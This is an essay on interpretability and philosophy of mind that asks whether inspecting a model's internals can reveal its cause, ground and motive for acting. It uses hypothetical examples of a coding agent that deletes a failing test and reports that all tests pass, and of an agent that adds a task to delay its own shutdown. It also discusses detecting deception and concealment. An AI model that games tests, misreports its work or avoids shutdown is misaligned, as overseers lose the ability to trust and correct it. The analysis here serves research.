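# Can interpretability reveal why an AI model acted? Claims of privileged access to a model's reasons

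## What does it mean to claim privileged access to a model's reasons?

Interpretability is the area of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, examines the numbers a network computes between input and output. This work is necessary because nobody writes a network's abilities by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

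Researchers increasingly use interpretability methods to explain why a model acted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists identifying hidden intents, such as deception, among the tasks that most require examining a model's internals. Explaining an action this way implies that the internals contain something the outputs do not show, and that someone is well placed to read it. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for special ways of knowing a mind. AI researchers have borrowed the term, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

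### From text to output

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Those lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds something to the list it receives. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms what has collected at each position. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic of one layer is:

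new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. A model with forty layers produces eight hundred such lists when it processes twenty tokens, and each list is often thousands of numbers long. Because every layer only adds to a running total, researchers can also split that total into the contributions of individual parts. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can record all of this exactly, but it is harder to say what any of it means.

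### Features, circuits and interventions

Early studies tried to read single neurons, the individual units inside the network. Many neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, so much of the field moved on to features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the concept shows up in behaviour. In the simplest case the structure is a direction, a fixed list of numbers that a researcher multiplies, entry by entry, with an activation. The sum of the products measures how strongly the concept is present. In practice, researchers often call a direction a feature once they have associated it with a concept, before showing that it has this causal effect.

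A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to copy activations by way of a much longer list with very few non-zero entries. An encoder E turns the activation h into the long list z, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder trades for sparsity. Each entry of z is a candidate feature. A person or another language model has to look at the texts on which the entry is most active and propose a name, such as "legal language", because the procedure doesn't supply one. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features such tools extract may be illusory or have no causal role.

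A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that researchers credit with a behaviour. Induction heads are a well-known example, in which two components of the model's attention modules, called heads, work together to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Some researchers look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces an ability across a dataset. Others trace the features that led to a single token in the reply to a single prompt. Both approaches produce a mechanistic explanation, which explains an output by the internal parts and steps that produced it.

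Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and validating the descriptions. Validation relies heavily on interventions, in which a researcher changes an internal state or an input and observes what happens to the output. She may set a feature to zero, add a direction to the activations, or paste in an activation recorded on a different prompt. For instance, adding or removing one direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests. Without such a test, a feature that is active whenever a model refuses might not contribute to the refusal. Barez and colleagues note that even with the test, researchers may fail to identify other structures that matter to refusal.

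### Whose access, and privileged over whom?

The philosopher William Alston gave the classic analysis of privileged access in *Varieties of Privileged Access* (1971). A person has privileged access to her current mental states if she is well placed to know about them in a way that nobody else is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can control their own activations, illustrates the idea with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement.

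Alston's main point was that "favourable" can mean very different things. It might mean infallibility, so that a belief about one's own state cannot be wrong, or omniscience, so that no state escapes notice. A weaker version is incorrigibility, which means that the belief might be false but nobody else could ever show it. Alston thought the most defensible version was weaker still. It holds that a belief about one's own current state is justified simply because one holds it, though other people may sometimes prove it false.

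His argument against the strong versions applies to reasons for action. In his example, an overprotective mother keeps her daughter away from society so that the girl will not grow into a rival. The mother sincerely denies this and says she only wants to protect her. It seems possible that she is mistaken about her own desire and that other people could show this. People therefore have imperfect knowledge of their own motives, so a model would not fall short of them merely because its knowledge of its motives was also imperfect.

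Incorrigibility also involves the authority to have the last word, which is different from knowledge. Alston quotes A. J. Ayer, who held that a person reporting present thoughts and feelings may not be infallible, "but still his word is sovereign". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), some philosophers explain this authority entirely by social practice. On their view, if someone says she believes it is raining and you answer "no, you don't", you have misunderstood the rules of conversation. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, likewise distinguishes the deference we owe to people's reports about themselves from their privileged self-knowledge.

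Privileged access to a language model's reasons can mean three things. A model has *self-access* if it can know more about its own states than an outsider could learn from its behaviour. A researcher has *observer access* if they can inspect the model's internals and learn more than its inputs and outputs show. An explanation has *authority* if people treat it as settling the matter against other evidence.

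The literature uses "privileged" for both a model's access to itself and an observer's access to the model. The privileged access hypothesis described by Barez and colleagues concerns models that interpret themselves. It holds that such a model, if researchers elicit the information in the right way, can access values and steps in its own processing that are "not reliably recoverable from external behavioural analysis alone". This is supposed to give the model an advantage over other interpreters of its behaviour. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues instead call information privileged when one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They cite Alston, whose formula reserves the privilege for the owner of the mental states, but anyone with the weights and the right software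 could have the access they describe.

A researcher might decode a fact from the activations that the model fails to report, and a model might report a state correctly before anyone has built a tool to read it. These two kinds of access are easiest to confuse with a verbalizer, a language model that takes another model's activations and describes them in words. Developers usually build the verbalizer from a copy of the model under study. Barez and colleagues treat the success of this method as indirect evidence for their hypothesis about self-interpretation. They list Li and colleagues' finding that a model can do well on some verbalizer benchmarks from the input text alone among the doubts about the hypothesis. Both results are arguably relevant to self-interpretation, since a copy reading the original is a little like a model reading itself. But a copy that has had extra training and takes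 in activations as data is also a research tool, and a good reading from it need not mean that the original model could have given the same account unaided.

Definitions of self-access also differ, mostly over what the outsider may use. Aoki and colleagues require that the model can reliably recover a quantity because its internal states encode it, while an observer who sees only the input and output texts cannot. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the term for the part of a model's computation that an external model cannot access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a model introspects only if its route to the information is more reliable than any route that a third party without special knowledge could take using the same amount of computation or less. They imagine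 an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say whether he has a fever, but so could anyone else who looked at the thermometer.

The choice of outsider matters in practice. Consider a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property off the activations. Under the definition of Aoki and colleagues, the probe is irrelevant because their outsider sees only text. Under the definition of Song and colleagues, an accurate probe that takes little compute would end the model's privilege, so a model could lose self-access without changing, just because interpretability tools improved. Whichever definition one prefers, the evidence so far that models have self-access is mixed, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes.

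Observer access requires more than recording a model's activations, because their meaning has to be established from other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about pain, which a brain scan can identify only because scientists earlier matched scans with what people reported. The names of features similarly depend on texts that somebody has read and sorted. A scan calibrated on many honest reports can still expose a dishonest one, and a well-tested feature might do the same for a model's account of itself. The reading's authority would then depend on how good the calibration was and whether the new case resembles the old ones.

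### Cause, ground and motive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the agent and reasons that explain what happened. For example, Othello kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Because she has not, nothing favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing.

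Claims about models need a slightly different division. The *cause* is what produced an output, the *ground* is the consideration the output was based on, and the *motive* is the aim the action served. Whether the action was a good idea is a separate question that scanning the model will not answer.

Imagine a coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a programmer's files. The programmer asks it to prepare a program for release. One test keeps failing, and a comment at the top of the test file reads "superseded by the new suite". The agent deletes the file and reports that all tests pass.

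A causal statement might be that a feature that responds to test-failure messages raised the probability of the delete command. To support it, a researcher can suppress the feature, rerun the model from the same point and see whether the probability falls. She should also suppress other features by a similar amount, in case any disturbance would have had the same effect. If the result holds up, she has found a cause, perhaps one of several, but she has not found anything that counted, for the agent, in favour of deleting the file. A cause need not be a consideration. In a study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people explained their preference for one product by its quality, although the products were identical and their positions apparently drove the choice.

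"The agent deleted the file because the file was out of date" gives the agent's ground for acting. It is true only if the model represented the file as out of date and that content led to the deletion. To test this, the researcher can change the comment to call the file current, leave the failing test in place, and see whether the agent still deletes the file. She can also express the original comment in quite different words. If only the word "superseded" sets off the deletion, the word looks more like a trigger than a consideration. She would also look inside the model for a state that tracks whether files are outdated, and check that altering it changes other decisions that ought to depend on the same fact, such as whether to update the file. The comment can be false and still supply the agent's ground. If no new suite exists, the agent, like Othello, acted on a supposed fact.

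"The agent deleted the file in order to hide the fault from the programmer" is a statement of motive. A harmless alternative is that the agent was tidying up the project. Both motives fit the same deed, as two motives fitted the conduct of Alston's mother, and both are compatible with the same failure-message feature. To choose between them, the researcher needs to know what the agent does when circumstances change. She could block the deletion and see whether the agent conceals the fault by other means, such as rewriting the value that the test expects. She could also check whether it still removes outdated files whose tests pass, and what it does when the programmer already knows about the fault. Evidence from the internals would have to include a state that represents the outcome before the agent acts, and intervening on that state should change the means the agent chooses. This would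 be hard to show with present tools, because an aim can shape dozens of commands. Barez and colleagues report that most methods for finding circuits explain the production of a single token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

Suppose, finally, that the transcript (the visible record of the session, including any written reasoning) contains the sentence "This file is obsolete, so I will remove it", while a feature that researchers have labelled "concealment" is active on the same line. Believing the sentence means crediting the model with self-access, while believing the feature means relying on observer access. Neither kind of access by itself gives anyone the authority to overrule the other. Which claims about cause, ground and motive can inspection of a model's internals support, and with what authority?

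## Could a model's internals contain its motives?

Suppose an AI agent is working through a list of tasks, and its operator has told it that she will shut it down when the list is empty. With one task left, the agent adds another, "check the log files for errors". One reader of the record concludes that the agent did this to avoid being shut down. Another thinks the agent had noticed that nobody had checked the logs. What would have to be true for either reader to be right?

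Philosophers have developed two main kinds of account of people's motives. On the causal account, a reason is a state inside the agent that causes the action. On the interpretationist account, an agent's beliefs and aims are the ones it has under the best overall interpretation of its behaviour. The choice between them affects what a researcher can hope to find inside a model.

### Reasons as inner causes

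In the 1950s many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. If you ask why a driver raised his arm and learn that he was signalling, you understand the action because you can place it in a setting of roads and rules. This seemed to be a different kind of explanation from giving a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, credits Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons and Causes" with demolishing this consensus.

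Davidson analysed a reason for an action as a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, paired with a belief that the action is of that kind. To act in order to avoid shutdown, our agent would need something like a wish to keep running and something like a belief that adding a task would keep it running. But someone can have such a pair, perform the action, and still have done it for a different reason. Davidson argued that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action.

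He also pointed out that one action has many descriptions. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. His wish for light explains his action described as turning on the light, but not the same action described as alerting a prowler. Our agent, in a single action, added a task and postponed its own shutdown. We can't tell from the postponement alone whether the agent acted for that purpose.

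If the causal account is right, a researcher with observer access could in principle locate the motive itself. She would look for one state that represents continued running as something to bring about and another that represents the effect of adding a task. She would then intervene on both to test whether they produced the command.

Davidson's own work complicates this. He imagined an Oedipus who is hurrying along a road to kill his father and kills an old man for blocking the way, not knowing that the man is his father. His desire to kill his father caused the killing, but it was not his reason for killing the old man. Davidson concluded that a reason has to cause the action in the right way, perhaps through a process of reasoning, and he doubted that anyone could define the right way using only belief, desire and cause. A state that represents the coming shutdown could also cause the extra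 task in the wrong way, for example by leading the model to imitate the checklists people write at the end of a project, which often include checking the logs.

Davidson also held that each particular mental event is a physical event, so a man's wanting a coffee this morning is something in his brain. But he thought that no physical description would pick out all and only the cases of wanting a coffee, and that any general link between mental and physical descriptions would remain rough and statistical. By the same reasoning, a researcher might correctly identify what moved our agent on one occasion without finding a "self-preservation feature" that she could trust in every other case.

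### Aims as the best interpretation

Davidson was also a founder of the interpretationist approach. In the 1970s he asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker if she began knowing nothing of his language, beliefs or desires. She can't work these out one at a time. If the speaker says "That's a shooting star", he may believe that some stars are small and cold, or he may use "star" for what we call meteorites. Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and right, and allows for errors later.

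The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that more than one interpretation can fit all the evidence. Two manuals for translating a language might each fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. Quine thought no further fact would make one of them the correct one. Davidson accepted much of this and thought it harmless, comparing it to our freedom to choose the zero point of a temperature scale.

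The same problem applies to motives, because every choice depends on both beliefs and desires. An interpreter can often attribute a different desire to an agent and still explain its behaviour if she also attributes a different belief. The agent with the task list may want to keep running and believe that a new task will delay the shutdown, or it may want to do a thorough job and believe that the logs need checking. Further evidence would rule out many such pairs, but Quine's argument implies that more than one could remain.

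In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out a method of interpretation that he called the intentional stance. You treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires. It has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation includes that belief. A lectern does not qualify, since explaining its stillness as a desire to stay put predicts nothing you did not already know.

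Dennett insisted that such beliefs are objective. He imagined Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so predict exactly how his fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares. If they saw only the movements, they would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. He conceded that two rival interpretations of a system might be about equally good, but thought this possibility negligible in practice for human beings, because they have so many connections with the world that few interpretations fit. A model that deals mostly with text has fewer such connections, so more rival interpretations may fit it.

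For Dennett, an internal state counts as a representation only because it helps regulate the behaviour of a system that the intentional stance already predicts. Davidson offered a closer parallel to interpretability. He imagined an artificial man called Art, whose makers understand its every physical detail and can predict its every movement. Davidson argued that even they could learn what Art believes or means only by interpreting its behaviour, as they would a person's.

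He thought the inside was still relevant. If the makers found a radio receiver in Art and learned that somebody was sending it instructions, they would no longer be tempted to credit it with a psychology. Something found inside a model can therefore overturn an interpretation of its behaviour. But an interpretationist can't identify a motive from the internals without interpretation, because what makes something a motive is the part it plays in the whole pattern.

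### A lookup table and a divided model

The philosopher Ned Block made famous the idea of a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one each time. Such a machine could add a task to the list in exactly the situations where an agent that wanted to keep running would. On the causal account, it would still have no motive to keep running, because each reply has its own entry and nothing in the table represents shutdown across different situations or combines with other states to produce a decision. Any aim would belong to whoever wrote the entries.

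The intentional stance would predict the table's behaviour very well, so Dennett's criterion seems to make it a believer. Many philosophers regard that as a reason to reject the criterion. A defender can answer that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs only 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

which far exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett made a related point about brains, which must rely on compact and flexible principles of representation to avoid an explosion of this kind. Versatile behaviour is therefore good evidence of a certain kind of interior. This defends the stance as a working method, but it doesn't answer the objection of principle, because the table would still pass the test if it could exist. Davidson's radio receiver suggests a better answer, which is to count what we know about the inside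 as part of the evidence from the start.

No language model is a complete lookup table, but a model might still produce some outputs the way a lookup table would. Stories about machines that resist being switched off are common, and a model could reproduce a scene from one without having any internal state that would guide it in an unfamiliar situation. A researcher can test for this by changing the situation until no familiar scene fits, then checking whether the model still finds a way to keep running.

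Suppose that a tool finds what its makers call a "goal of avoiding shutdown" in our agent's activations throughout its work, yet in thousands of trials the agent ignores every chance to delay shutdown. A causal theorist can say that the agent has the desire but doesn't act on it, as people often fail to act on theirs. On this theory, whether a particular action served the desire depends on whether the state the tool found helped to produce that action.

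An interpretationist would first suspect that the state was mislabelled. A state that never steers the agent away from shutdown is a poor candidate for an aim, and may register only that a shutdown is coming. She would reconsider if the state predicted some behaviour, such as the agent delaying the shutdown when told that the operator is away. The best interpretation might then include both the aim and a belief about being watched. If the state and the behaviour never matched, she could follow Dennett, who thought that when people deceive themselves, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe or want. A stronger realist would reply that there is a fact and that the interpreter has failed to find it.

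This dispute bears on lie detection. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a key strategy in which researchers try to identify a model's "beliefs" from its internals and look for mismatches with its outputs. An interpretationist can trust the internal state over the model's words if it fits the rest of the model's behavior better, but has no reason to trust it merely because it is internal.

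### What is the state about?

The causal account requires internal states that are about something. An interpretationist can credit a system with aims without finding such states, though she may use them as evidence where they exist. On either account, researchers can find such a state without knowing what it is about. Williams and colleagues explain this with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal item that causes the effects, such as a direction in a model's activations, and the *content* is what the vehicle represents. Researchers often blur the two by using the word "feature" both for a direction and for what the direction supposedly represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

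Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is strongly active on sentences about Dallas, Houston and Austin. She labels it "Texas", but it might instead represent a handful of large Texan cities. To find out, she needs texts about Texas that don't involve those cities, such as a description of a remote ranch in west Texas. She can also add the direction to the activations during an unrelated conversation and see whether the model starts to discuss the state or only its cities. Even after all her tests, she may be unable to tell whether the direction represents "Texas" or "the state that Dallas is in". And if it is also weakly active on Oklahoma City, she must decide whether the model is misclassifying Oklahoma as Texas or the direction represented something broader than Texas all along.

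Real features raise the same difficulty. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that other bridges can activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. He groups philosophical theories of content around two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, perhaps those of training. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. Probes rely mainly on the information principle, and interventions rely mainly on the use principle. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is sufficient by itself. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several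 possible interpretations of a state.

Content can also depend on things outside the system. Dennett's example is a thermostat. If you disconnect its control mechanism from the boiler and attach it to a water tank, the same internal state is then about the water level, although nothing inside has changed. He thought such substitutions become harder as a system grows more complex. They are still easy to imagine for an AI agent, which might have identical activations whether its commands reach a real server or a simulated one. A direction that is active when a text mentions shutdown might represent the end of the agent's own run, the switching off of any computer, or an event in a story. The statement about our agent's motive is true only if the direction represents the first of these.

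### From concepts to beliefs and goals

A state in a model might have a definite content and still not be a motive. Chalmers's paper is mainly about this difference. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers therefore need to find whole propositions, and then the model's attitude to them. A model might believe that the server will keep running, have this as a goal, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls the attempt to recover such attitudes *propositional interpretability*.

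He challenges the field to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A more ambitious version would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped form it. For the agent with the task list, the decisive entries would be the parts of a Davidsonian reason: a goal of staying on, a judgement that a new task would achieve this, and a link from both to the command.

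Chalmers's project descends from the philosopher David Lewis's version of radical interpretation. Lewis asked how to work out what a man called Karl believed, desired and meant from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has that much information about a human brain, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system. Chalmers wants to start from those and add facts about the environment where the content of the system's states depends on them.

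Chalmers says the project can use thin notions of belief and desire that don't require a mind. This is his reply to people who object that a language model has no mind and so cannot have either. In this thin sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and describing it this way helps predict what it will do. Our agent could likewise aim to keep running without caring whether it succeeds.

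When Chalmers reviewed the available methods in early 2025, he found that each supplied a part of such a log:

- **Causal tracing** disrupts a model's activations and restores them piece by piece to find which ones matter for a fact. Researchers used it to find where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, and then edited the model to put the tower in Rome. It went on to advise people to fly to Rome to see it. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".
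- **Probes** can recover propositions. One set read the positions of the pieces from a model trained on the board game Othello, and another worked out from a short text that Greg lives in Italy. Researchers had to decide in advance what kinds of proposition to look for.
- **Sparse autoencoders** can turn up things nobody was looking for, but these are mostly concepts. A "sycophancy" feature is active when a model flatters the user, which does not show that the model has the goal of flattering anyone.
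- **Written reasoning** comes in whole sentences and sometimes mentions goals. It is often inaccurate or incomplete as a record of what the model computed.

Goals are the largest gap. To train a probe for true statements, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. To train one for goals, they would need cases where they already know a model's goal, and they rarely have these except in models deliberately trained to have a known goal. Williams and colleagues likewise describe the difference between believing something and intending to bring it about as important but under-investigated.

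Belief has received more attention. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal state as a belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The state should be *accurate* on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be *coherent*, so that rewording a sentence does not change the belief and the belief in a statement fits the belief in its negation. It should be *uniform*, so that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. The model should also *use* the state as a belief when it produces its output.

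Accuracy alone proved a poor guide to what a probe detects. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that appeared to tell a model's true statements from its false ones. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original examples. Coherence is easier to test in one way, since you can check that a model treats "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "it is odd" as opposites without knowing which is true. But a probe could also pass this test by tracking another coherent property, such as what most Westerners believe.

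The evidence on uniformity is mildly discouraging. The researchers Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sometimes differed between positive and negative statements about cities. They also tested use, by altering the supposed truth direction and checking whether the model then misjudged statements. That is a good test when the task is to say "true" or "false". In other tasks it is harder to know what a belief should do, because that depends on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but would behave quite differently. So a full test for belief requires some knowledge of goals, which is the interdependence Davidson described.

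Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking inside models partly because behaviour provided so little evidence. Models did no long-term planning, and nobody could test their beliefs by offering them bets for money. The point about planning is out of date, since agents now carry out long tasks by themselves and leave detailed records. Both interpretationists and researchers who want to check what an internal state is for now have much more evidence than they did in 2024.

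### Whose motive would it be?

All of this assumes that there is someone or something that has the motive. Suppose we ask the same model to review the record of the task list. It might condemn the extra task as an improper attempt to delay the shutdown, even though it added that task itself when it was working as the agent. It would then be unclear which response expresses the model's attitude to being shut down. If its aims change with the wording of a prompt, perhaps it has no stable aims. Davidson's view gives some support to this doubt, because he thought that we can make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes.

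People are inconsistent too. Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith had people choose between the same pairs of options in session after session. At first, some preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. After six sessions these circles had almost disappeared, although the participants had received no feedback. But when Davidson counted the option each person had picked more often in each pair across all the sessions as the one they preferred, he found hardly any inconsistency, so their preferences had been stable all along even though their individual choices varied.

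A researcher could do the same with a model, running it thousands of times under different prompts to see whether an aim persists. But Davidson also took the study as a warning that an interpreter can easily find a consistent pattern, because she can dismiss the choices that do not fit as mistakes. She should decide what will count as a mistake before she looks at the results.

For cases that remain mixed, Chalmers suggests the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but may have something like a belief relative to a context. The comparison with people is limited, however, because someone who acts out of character will remember it later and can be asked to explain herself, while a standard language model carries no memory from one conversation to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how much stability over time a model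 should show before we say it has beliefs.

A brief motive can still be real. Davidson remarked that a man may boast from vanity just once. On this run and under this prompt, our agent may likewise have added the task to avoid being shut down. That motive would explain what it did, but it would be weak evidence that the same model will resist shutdown when someone else gives it a different list.

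## What does an intervention on the internals prove?

If a motive is an inner cause, anyone who attributes one to a model has to show that some internal state helped produce the action. Researchers look for that evidence by intervening on the model, mostly in three ways.

### Removing, replacing and pushing a state

*Ablation* removes a part of the model. The next layer still needs a list of numbers as input, so the researcher replaces the part's output with zeros, its average activation, or noise. If the model then stops refusing dangerous requests, the part probably contributed to refusal.

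*Patching* replaces an activation with one recorded on another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher records an activation while the model processes the Colosseum prompt, inserts it at the same place while the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and checks whether the answer becomes "Rome". If it does, that place can carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

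*Steering* pushes an activation along a direction *v* with a chosen strength α:

new activation = old activation + αv

One common way to find *v* is to subtract the average activation on texts without some behaviour from the average on texts with it.

These experiments can support different claims about a part of the model. Barez and colleagues call a part S *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and *sufficient* if the behaviour still occurs when only S is active. Both are matters of degree. If M is the model's score on the behaviour, then

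necessity of S = 1 − (M with S ablated ÷ M of the intact model)

sufficiency of S = M with everything except S ablated ÷ M of the intact model

If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, but only 18% without S, the necessity of S is 0.8. If the same model scores 63% with S alone, the sufficiency of S is 0.7. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

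Redundancy is one reason. If either of two routes can produce an answer, ablating one doesn't change the answer, so neither counts as necessary, although each is sufficient. The researcher should also compare S with random parts of the same size and check whether removing S harms unrelated abilities.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Necessity and sufficiency measure how much a part matters, but they don't establish what it computes. To establish that, researchers compare the network with a simple algorithm that people can understand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that we already know, in one sense, every causal fact about a network, because each number in it follows from others by known arithmetic. In that form the facts explain nothing to a human reader. Their theory defines when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of the arithmetic.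 Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing the variable must have the same effect as changing the part.

The test is an *interchange intervention*, a form of patching carried out on the algorithm and the network in parallel. Both process a base input, except that one variable, and the part matched to it, take the values they would have on a second, source input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the two outputs agree. For a variable V matched to a part P, with n possible inputs,

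IIA = (1/n²) × Σ [A(b, V←s) = N(b, P←s)]

The sum runs over all pairs of a base input b and a source input s. A is the algorithm's output after the swap, and N is the network's. The bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example that one can check by hand. A tiny network has to decide whether two statements, x and y, are both true. It receives 1 for true and 0 for false and computes

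p = 0.45x + 0.05y

q = 0.05x + 0.5y

The network outputs "true" if p + q is greater than 1. This happens only when both statements are true, so the output is correct for all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm stores x in one variable and y in another, then checks whether both are true. Does the network work this way, with p standing for x and q for y?

In one swap, only y is true in the base input, only x is true in the source input, and the first variable is taken from the source. The algorithm now has a true x from the source and a true y from the base, so it answers "true". The network takes p = 0.45 from the source and keeps q = 0.5 from the base. These sum to 0.95, so the network answers "false". There are 16 possible swaps for each of the two variables, and the network disagrees with the algorithm on three of each 16. The accuracy is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%, even though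 the network answers all four inputs correctly when nothing is swapped. One more training step, designed to improve the match, raised the accuracy to 100% without changing any of those four answers.

No ordinary input gives this network p = 0.45 together with q = 0.5, and the other failed swaps also create combinations that no ordinary input produces. These failures still count against the algorithm, even if it describes the network correctly in every situation the network will ever meet, because it was meant to describe how the parts work separately, and only unusual combinations can test that. For language models, researchers can try only a sample of swaps and rarely see perfect accuracy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues treat higher accuracy as stronger justification for reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network.

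### From Dallas to Sacramento

The best-known test of this kind on a commercial model used a geography question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

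To find out, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features were active on one prompt and how they influenced each other and the output. They named the features and grouped related ones by hand. One path led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Another led from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model seemed to reason in two steps and take a shortcut at the same time.

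They named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, then intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". With "Dallas" suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it gave an answer that was not a capital.

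For the main test, the researchers changed Dallas to Oakland in the prompt and found "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. When they went back to the original prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin should not have switched to "Sacramento", since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats the case as the best standard available, because the explanation predicted a particular new answer and the experiment could have refuted it. But the swap shows only that the "Texas" group can control the answer. The memorised link may still have contributed to the original "Austin". The "California" features may also favour "Sacramento" whatever the question. A useful control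 would be to activate them in a prompt that asks for the state's largest city and see whether the model says "Los Angeles".

### A graph of a different model

The features in the graph belong to a *replacement model*, not to Haiku itself. The researchers trained this model to imitate Haiku with parts that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes its main component, a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to copy an activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

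The imitation is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest replacement for a different, 18-layer model without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because they had left out prompts on which the original was very confident. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was 21.7%.

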